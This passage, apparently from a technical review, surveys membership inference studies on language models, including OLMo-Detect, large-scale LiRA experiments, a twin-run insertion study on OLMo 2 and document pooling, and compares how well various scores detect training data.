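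The experiment favours the method in several ways. To increase memorisation, Rita and colleagues gave all 500 test images a wrong label in every model that trained on them. A model that has never trained on a dog labelled "aeroplane" should assign that label a low probability for both the picture and its variations, which probably makes the neighbours unusually good substitutes. They also report the best result over 36 combinations of settings for the image generator, and choose the early copy that reveals the most. They leave language models to future work. Text has no equivalent of the strength setting, and membership effects in pretraining are far smaller than the effect of memorising a false label.

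### OLMo-Detect: members matched to non-members

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi et al., 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to match members to non-members instead of relying on a random split. It covers nine kinds of text from the pretraining, mid-training and post-training of OLMo 2.

Shi and colleagues first chose the non-members, taking texts from the same sources as the training data, either from held-out sets or from material the developers had not used. They then searched the full training data for every stretch of 13 consecutive tokens in each text and kept the text only if fewer than 20% of those stretches appeared there. On average, about 5% did.

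Where the developers had filtered a source by quality, the leftover texts would be worse than the training texts, so Shi and colleagues took non-members from just below the developers' cutoff and members from just above it. Finally, they used a search algorithm to choose a set of members that closely matched the non-members in word frequencies, number of texts and total length, and had similar dates where these were known. A classifier given only word counts had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of text, so the matching had worked at the level of words.

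Members and non-members may still differ, because only the non-members were filtered, as with the overlap filter that Duan and colleagues tried on Pythia. Some members may therefore contain more stock phrases that also occur in other documents, which would lower their loss for reasons unrelated to their own membership. Word counts might not reveal this difference, and Shi and colleagues don't test for it.

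The table gives AUCs averaged over four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Score | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| zlib score | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Scrambled text (Ye and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Neighbour score | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

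The neighbour score did worse than loss at every stage. The gap was smallest in pretraining, where no score did well, and largest in post-training. The neighbour score improved with model size, from 0.56 on the smallest model to 0.63 on the largest, but loss improved from 0.60 to 0.69. Scrambled neighbours did slightly better than loss overall, but their advantage was much smaller than on the dated test sets. The zlib score had the highest average of the 15 methods that need no labelled examples, although it was introduced in 2020 and had done little better than loss on Pythia. Shi and colleagues do not explain why it did so well.

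Labelled examples did not help much either. A version of CAMIA trained on known members and non-members also reached an AUC of 0.68 when the examples came from the same kind of text as the test, but only 0.61 when they came from the other eight kinds. A trained method such as Mozaffari and Marathe's could have the same weakness, though Shi and colleagues did not test it.

The high results in mid-training come largely from three sets of curated maths problems, including GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Methods with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 averaged 0.88, 0.90 and 0.74 on these sets. The same methods averaged only 0.57 on mathematical web pages and 0.61 on questions from a maths forum, so mathematics as a subject doesn't explain the high results. Without these three sets, the gap between the best and worst training stages shrank from 0.17 to 0.06.

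Exact repetition doesn't explain it either. Members from the general web pages typically occurred nine times in the training data, but the same methods averaged an AUC of only 0.62 on them. Members from the set with an AUC of 0.74 occurred about 1.5 times. The training data may have contained many reworded versions of the curated problems, which a count of exact copies would miss. These would reinforce the originals just as Shilov and colleagues' near-copies did. This is conjecture, since Shi and colleagues did not look for such versions.

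They also removed the matching to see how the scores changed. For seven of the nine kinds of text, they kept the same non-members but drew the members at random, matching only the number of texts and the total length. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of the loss rose by 0.29 and the AUC of the zlib score fell by 0.31. The AUC of the neighbour score never changed by more than 0.12. The neighbour score's design should have roughly this effect, because a text and its neighbours have the same topic, period and style, and the subtraction removes much of what they share.

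But the neighbour score's AUC still changed by more than chance would explain on six of the seven kinds of text. The score was as steady as it was partly because it detected membership only weakly, and random guessing would not respond to the shift at all. Three other methods whose AUC changed by 0.12 or less were close to guessing even on the matched texts. The neighbour score did better than those three, but the subtraction that protected it from differences in topic and date probably also removed much of the membership effect.

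## 2025–2026: How much training on a text lowers its loss

When a score does little better than guessing, either training has left almost no trace of the texts or the score misses the trace. OLMo-Detect can't show which, because nobody knows what loss its members would have had if the model hadn't been trained on them. Finding out requires training more models. Hayes and colleagues trained thousands of small ones, and Banaei and colleagues repeated one stage of a released model's training with their own documents added.

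### LiRA on thousands of small models

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a large public collection of web text. They trained each model on a random half of the same pool, so the texts it had trained on were, on average, as difficult as the texts it had not. They then ran LiRA, comparing each target model with 128 reference models, about half of which had trained on any given text.

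More reference models would hardly have helped. On a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.594 with four reference models to 0.678 with 64, but going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%.

In the main test, each model made one pass over its data, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a given amount of computation.

| Parameters | AUC |
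|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every size because the data grew in proportion to the model. They suggest that small differences between training runs, or the scaling rule itself, may have caused the jumps. When all the models trained on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more, and LiRA caught a steadily rising share of members at low false-positive rates.

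Repetition had a much clearer effect. The AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through seven million texts. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference between the starting value and the 0.683 in the table to a different learning rate. With only 524,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after 13.

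Another experiment kept the total amount of training fixed. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. After the first of those two passes, the AUC was 0.628, so most of the increase came with the second.

A high AUC did not guarantee that LiRA caught more members at very low false-positive rates, where it sometimes caught fewer after later passes than after earlier ones. Its decisions about single texts were also unstable. Across 64 target models, LiRA correctly identified a given member with an average probability of 0.543 and a typical standard deviation of 0.143 between models. The final version of *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* concludes that many of these decisions are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

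Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members for the 140-million-parameter model, and found that 713 were members. Half of all the candidates were members, so picking 1,000 texts at random would have found about 500.

None of the 713 texts could practically be extracted. The researchers took the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that the model would continue with the next 50. Even for the easiest member, that probability was about one in 100,000. Someone would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the continuation at least once.

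### One training stage, run twice

Banaei and colleagues could measure the membership effect under a real developer's training recipe because the Allen Institute for AI had released the materials needed to repeat the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. These were the model as it was before mid-training, the 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, and the random seed that fixed their order. The researchers repeated the stage from the same starting point with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of the 4,096-token chunks with their own documents. The official run, without these replacements, served as the twin.

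The documents were mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. Banaei and colleagues grouped them by source and length, sorted each group by how predictable the documents were to the starting model, and paired adjacent documents, which produced 7,814 pairs. From each pair, they chose one document at random to insert and held out the other. For documents meant to be new to the model, the researchers had first searched its pretraining and mid-training data and removed any document that shared a passage of 40 words or more with that data.

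To measure the membership effect, they computed how much lower each document's loss was under the new model than under the twin, then subtracted the held-out partner's drop from the inserted document's drop. For arXiv papers inserted once, loss fell by an average of about 0.065 nats per token. Their partners' loss fell by about 0.042 nats, which leaves a membership effect of about 0.023.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document in each pair appearing once in the new run. This single appearance lowered the document's loss by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, far more than the standard error of 0.0004. The inserted document's loss fell further than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs.

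The effect varied widely across pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats. If the differences had been normally distributed, the text used in training would have had the lower loss in only about 76% of pairs. A minority of pairs with very large differences must therefore account for much of the spread.

The twin was trained without any of the inserted documents, so comparing the two models does not exactly isolate the effect of any one document. Every inserted document also started at the beginning of a chunk, both in training and when the researchers measured its loss, which may have made the effect easier to detect. The experiment covers only one small model and the last part of its next-token training.

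### Papers the model never saw

The drop in loss on held-out papers is a problem when comparing a model with a reference. For arXiv papers that neither model had trained on, the loss was 0.0421 nats lower under the new model than under the twin, nearly twice the 0.0232-nat effect of training on a paper itself. The drop was 0.0107 nats for unseen Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for unseen Stack Exchange posts.

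The most likely reason is that arXiv papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens, and training on so many papers made other papers more predictable too. The two runs also used different hardware and software settings, and Banaei and colleagues can't rule out that these differences contributed.

Someone with the twin but no comparable non-members could easily mistake this spread for an effect of membership. An unseen arXiv paper typically had a larger drop in loss than a Stack Exchange post that was in the training data. The post's drop was only about 0.032 nats, the sum of its membership effect (0.0251 nats) and the spread for its source.

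Banaei and colleagues also measured how much of the effect of training on one version of a paper carries over to another. They inserted some papers as LaTeX typesetting code, then measured the loss on text taken from the PDFs. The membership effect on the PDF text was about 35% of the effect on the LaTeX (95% confidence interval of 10% to 53%). A neighbour with one changed word is much closer to its original, so it probably shares more of the effect.

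The researchers originally compared inserted papers in LaTeX with held-out papers in PDF. The twin alone, which had trained on neither group, separated them with an AUC of 0.84. When both groups were in the same format, its AUC fell to just under 0.5. The researchers therefore excluded these papers from their main results.

### How much each score recovers

The effect was large enough to measure precisely across thousands of pairs, so the experiment can show how much of it each score detects. The table gives results for the 4,832 main pairs. The earlier checkpoint is the released model from just before mid-training. The retrained model comes from another official run on the same mid-training data in a different order.

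| Score | Reference | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib score | none | 0.517 | 1.2% |
| Loss | none | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| Min-K% | none | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| Min-K%++ | none | 0.559 | 1.5% |
| Surprise | none | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| Reference score | earlier checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Reference score | retrained model | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| Reference score | twin | 0.767 | 3.8% |
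| Reference score with Min-K% | twin | 0.816 | 5.0% |

The surprise score averages ℓ_t − μ_t, the loss on each token minus the model's expected loss at that position. It recovered about a quarter of the twin's advantage over guessing, while plain loss recovered about 7%. Scores without a reference therefore fail mainly because they don't separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the text, even though the effect is present.

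The earlier checkpoint recovered about 39%. Like an untuned reference for a fine-tuned model, it had not been trained on any of the new data, so the comparison also reflects everything else the model learned from 50 billion tokens.

The retrained model recovered 92%. The losses of two official runs with different data orders typically differed by 0.0075 nats on documents that neither run had seen, much less than the variation in the membership effect. However, this reference had exactly the right training data, which an outsider can rarely reproduce.

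Even using the twin, few individual documents could be identified as training data. Banaei and colleagues tried to use its reference score to list documents the model had been trained on, with only about 5% of the entries wrong. They could not list a single document at that error rate, even when the model had been trained on half the candidates.

They did not test neighbour comparison, so their results don't show how much of the 0.022-nat effect it would recover. Their two models would be well suited to measuring this. Comparing the twin's loss on a document with its loss on the document's neighbours would directly show how much the edits alone raise the loss. Comparing the two models' losses on the neighbours, after correcting for the general drop on similar documents, would show how much of the membership effect had spread to the neighbours.

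### The disagreement over Min-K%++

In this experiment Min-K%++ did better than Min-K%, with an AUC of 0.559 compared with 0.527. On OLMo-Detect, Shi and colleagues found the opposite, with average AUCs of 0.56 for Min-K%++ and 0.66 for Min-K%. The AUC of Min-K%++ is almost the same in both studies, so the difference to explain is the much higher AUC of Min-K% on OLMo-Detect.

Shi and colleagues did not match members and non-members on difficulty, so the members may have been easier to predict for reasons unrelated to membership. Any such difference would help Min-K%, while Min-K%++ should remove part of it by subtracting the expected loss. Banaei and colleagues paired their documents by difficulty before training, so Min-K% did not have this advantage there.

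Shi and colleagues instead suggest that standardising each token removes some of the membership signal. This is most plausible for text that a model has learned very well, where the standardised score can rise when it should fall. The two scores indeed differed most in mid-training (0.75 against 0.56), where the curated maths problems were unusually easy to detect. In pretraining, the figures were 0.57 and 0.51.

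Both explanations may be partly right. When Banaei and colleagues combined Min-K% with the twin's reference score, the AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.816. With Min-K%++ instead, it fell to 0.665. Once the twin's score had accounted for difficulty, standardising apparently did more harm than good. Without a reference, the partial correction for difficulty that standardising provides may have outweighed the loss of signal.

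The advantage of Min-K%++ in their experiment was also uneven, coming mainly from arXiv papers, where the AUCs were 0.613 and 0.537. On Stack Exchange posts they were 0.525 and 0.513. Surprise did at least as well while using every token, so the improvement probably came from comparing each token with its expected loss rather than from selecting the least likely ones. The evidence for this is weak, because surprise also omits the division by the standard deviation and its confidence interval overlaps with Min-K%++'s.

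### Allowing for length and source

The reference score is an average over tokens, and an average over a few hundred tokens is less reliable than one over ten thousand. Banaei and colleagues therefore divided the average drop in loss by its standard error:

standardised drop = average drop per token / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the drops on individual tokens and n is the number of tokens. Because the drops on nearby tokens tend to be similar, the researchers reduced n to an effective number, typically 74% of the actual count.

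Suppose two documents each have a loss 0.05 nats per token lower than under the twin, and s is 0.5 for both. The shorter has 400 effective tokens, so its standard error is 0.025 and its standardised drop is 2. The longer has 10,000, so its standard error is 0.005 and its standardised drop is 10. Their reference scores are identical, but noise in individual tokens is much less likely to explain the longer document's drop.

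With the twin as the reference, the correction raised the share of members caught from 3.8% to 8.8% at a 1% false positive rate, and from 0.19% to 2.94% at a 0.1% rate. The AUC barely changed, from 0.767 to 0.778, so the correction helps to pick out the clearest cases but does little for the ranking as a whole.

The standardised drop still needs a threshold based on real non-members. A cutoff of 2.33 would flag 1% of non-members if their drops were only random noise, but it flagged 48% because training on similar documents had lowered their loss too.

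That spread also makes a single threshold for all sources work badly. The unseen arXiv papers had the largest drops, so they determined the threshold, and most Stack Exchange posts in the training data fell below it. Setting a separate threshold for each source, still at 1% false positives, raised the overall share of members caught to 16.5% with the ordinary reference score and 31.4% with the standardised version.

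| Source | Membership effect, nats per token | AUC | Members caught with the ordinary reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange posts | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Older Wikipedia pages missing from the training data | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| Wikipedia pages created later | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
| arXiv papers | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |
| Openings of arXiv papers | 0.0264 | 0.713 | 2.8% |

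The average effect was similar for all five sources, but detection depended on how much the scores varied within each source. The effects on arXiv papers and Stack Exchange posts were nearly equal, but the AUCs were far apart. The arXiv scores may have varied so much partly because the other inserted papers made some papers more predictable than others. Inserting a single paper would avoid this source of noise, so the arXiv results could underestimate what a true single-document twin would detect.

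For long arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 using the first 16 tokens to 0.726 using the first 4,096, and including the rest of the paper added almost nothing. By then, noise in individual tokens was small compared with the differences between papers.

The detection rates by source are also optimistic, because each threshold depended on only a few non-members, and the guesser needed to know the document's source and have comparable documents that were certainly not in the training data. With the retrained model as the reference, separate thresholds for each source detected 8.2% of members, or 20.2% with standardisation. With the earlier checkpoint as the reference, they detected under 3% with or without standardisation.

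### Repeated exposure

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times.

| Copies | Membership effect, nats per token | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | – |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 100% |

The effect was nearly proportional to the number of copies, with no sign of levelling off. Detection with the twin became likely between four and eight copies. The detection rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level from two to 16 copies and 40 at 32 copies, so each threshold depended on one or two held-out papers. Placing four copies close together instead of spreading them through the stage made little difference, with an effect of 0.0757 nats.

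The same number of copies may leave a much weaker trace in a larger dataset. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times. They found that memorisation depended on how often a text occurred relative to the size of the training data. For example, a password that appeared once was memorised better in the smaller dataset. Eight copies among 50 billion tokens of mid-training are therefore not equivalent to eight among trillions of tokens of pretraining.

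Removing duplicates barely changed Hayes and colleagues' average result, with an AUC of 0.683 on the original C4 and 0.680 on a version without near-identical openings. But the filter removed only about 4% of the texts, so even a large change for the repeated ones could have had little effect on the average.

### Forgetting during training

Banaei and colleagues measured the membership effect in copies of the OLMo 2 models saved every 1,000 training steps, and found that the models had forgotten some of what they learned from the inserted documents. Measuring only at the end of mid-training would have missed this, because by then the effect was about the same for documents inserted early and late.

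| When the document was inserted | Effect at the next saved copy, nats per token | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

The learning rate fell steadily to zero over the stage, so early documents changed the model much more than late ones. But later training undid most of that change, and the effects remaining at the end happened to be about the same for early and late documents. Across all the documents, about 68% of the effect first measured remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further steps and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The actual forgetting was greater, because the first measurement came on average 495 steps after the document, when the model had already forgotten some of it.

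A different learning-rate schedule could make the order of the data matter. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, texts seen late in training were easier to detect. Their learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, so late texts still caused fairly large changes to the model, which may explain the difference.

Wei and colleagues trained six models with text inserted at different phases and found that models can forget text once it stops appearing in training. They advise developers to put sensitive data early in training. In OLMo 2's mid-training stage, putting data early would have made almost no difference to the final effect.

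### What post-training leaves behind

To see whether post-training removes the evidence, Banaei and colleagues applied OLMo 2's official post-training recipe to both the new model and the twin. Training on example answers reduced the average effect from 0.0221 to 0.0155 nats. Training on comparisons between answers raised it to 0.0199, and after reinforcement learning it was 0.0196, or 89% of its original size.

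The AUC fell more, from 0.767 to 0.697, because the differences between documents became noisier. Post-training also changed which documents showed the effect most strongly. The correlation between pairs' results before and after the full recipe was only 0.32. The AUC dropped from 0.962 to 0.745 on Stack Exchange posts but rose from 0.718 to 0.737 on arXiv papers.

These results assume a twin that has gone through the same post-training. If an outsider compared a finished assistant with a model that had only been pretrained, the difference in loss would also include the effects of post-training.

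### Evidence from many documents

An effect too small to identify one document can still show that a model trained on a collection. If the errors for different documents are independent, the standard error of an average over n pairs is the standard deviation divided by √n. For 13 pairs with a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats, the standard error is about 0.0086 nats, so the average effect of 0.0221 nats is about 2.6 standard errors above zero.

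The number of pairs needed for a given reliability follows from

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation / average effect)²

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The result is just over 12, so 13 pairs are enough. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 pairs at random from their data, the test detected the effect 81% of the time. The test needed seven pairs with the standardised score. With the ordinary score, it needed 14 if the reference was the retrained model and 87 if it was the earlier checkpoint.

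The small number depends on having well-matched partners for the documents. Averaging reduces random errors but not systematic differences between the groups. When the researchers compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly classed the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Someone who suspects a developer of using their work rarely has a set of similar texts that were left out of the training data at random. A positive result also doesn't identify which documents in the collection the model trained on.

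Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, pooled documents without using a reference model. They tested Pythia models on random splits of the Pile, dividing each document into passages that fitted into the model's context. They computed ten scores for each passage, including perplexity, the zlib score and several versions of Min-K%. A simple classifier, trained on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, combined these into one score. Finally, they used a statistical test to compare the passages of a document or collection with passages from known non-members. These are the AUCs for the model with 6.9 billion parameters:

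| Unit tested | arXiv | Wikipedia | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Passage | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.513 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.844 | 0.709 |

Small differences in the AUC for single passages became large ones for collections. A passage AUC of 0.51 led to collection AUCs between 0.5 and 0.65, while 0.53 led to values between 0.6 and 0.9. Pooling passages did not create a signal when single passages gave none. On GitHub code, for example, the AUC for collections of 500 was 0.497.

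With the twin, Banaei and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.990 from only 20 pooled, unpaired documents. The models and texts differ, but a good reference reduces the material needed.

The lower collection results from Puerto and colleagues could be due to chance. The Pile has only about 4,800 held-out arXiv papers, so the researchers built 1,000 overlapping collections from them. If there were 4,000 members and 4,000 non-members to draw from, the average scores of the two pools would differ slightly by chance, and that difference would carry over to every collection. For collections of 500, a typical difference would produce an AUC of about 0.64 or 0.36 even if the model had learned nothing from the members. The arXiv result of 0.943 is far outside that range. The Hacker News result of 0.709 is less convincing, and its standard deviation between runs was 0.34.

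Pooling works with far fewer texts after fine-tuning. Puerto and colleagues tested Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, after fine-tuning it on question-answering datasets. The AUC was 0.793 for a single question and 0.993 for a set of 20.
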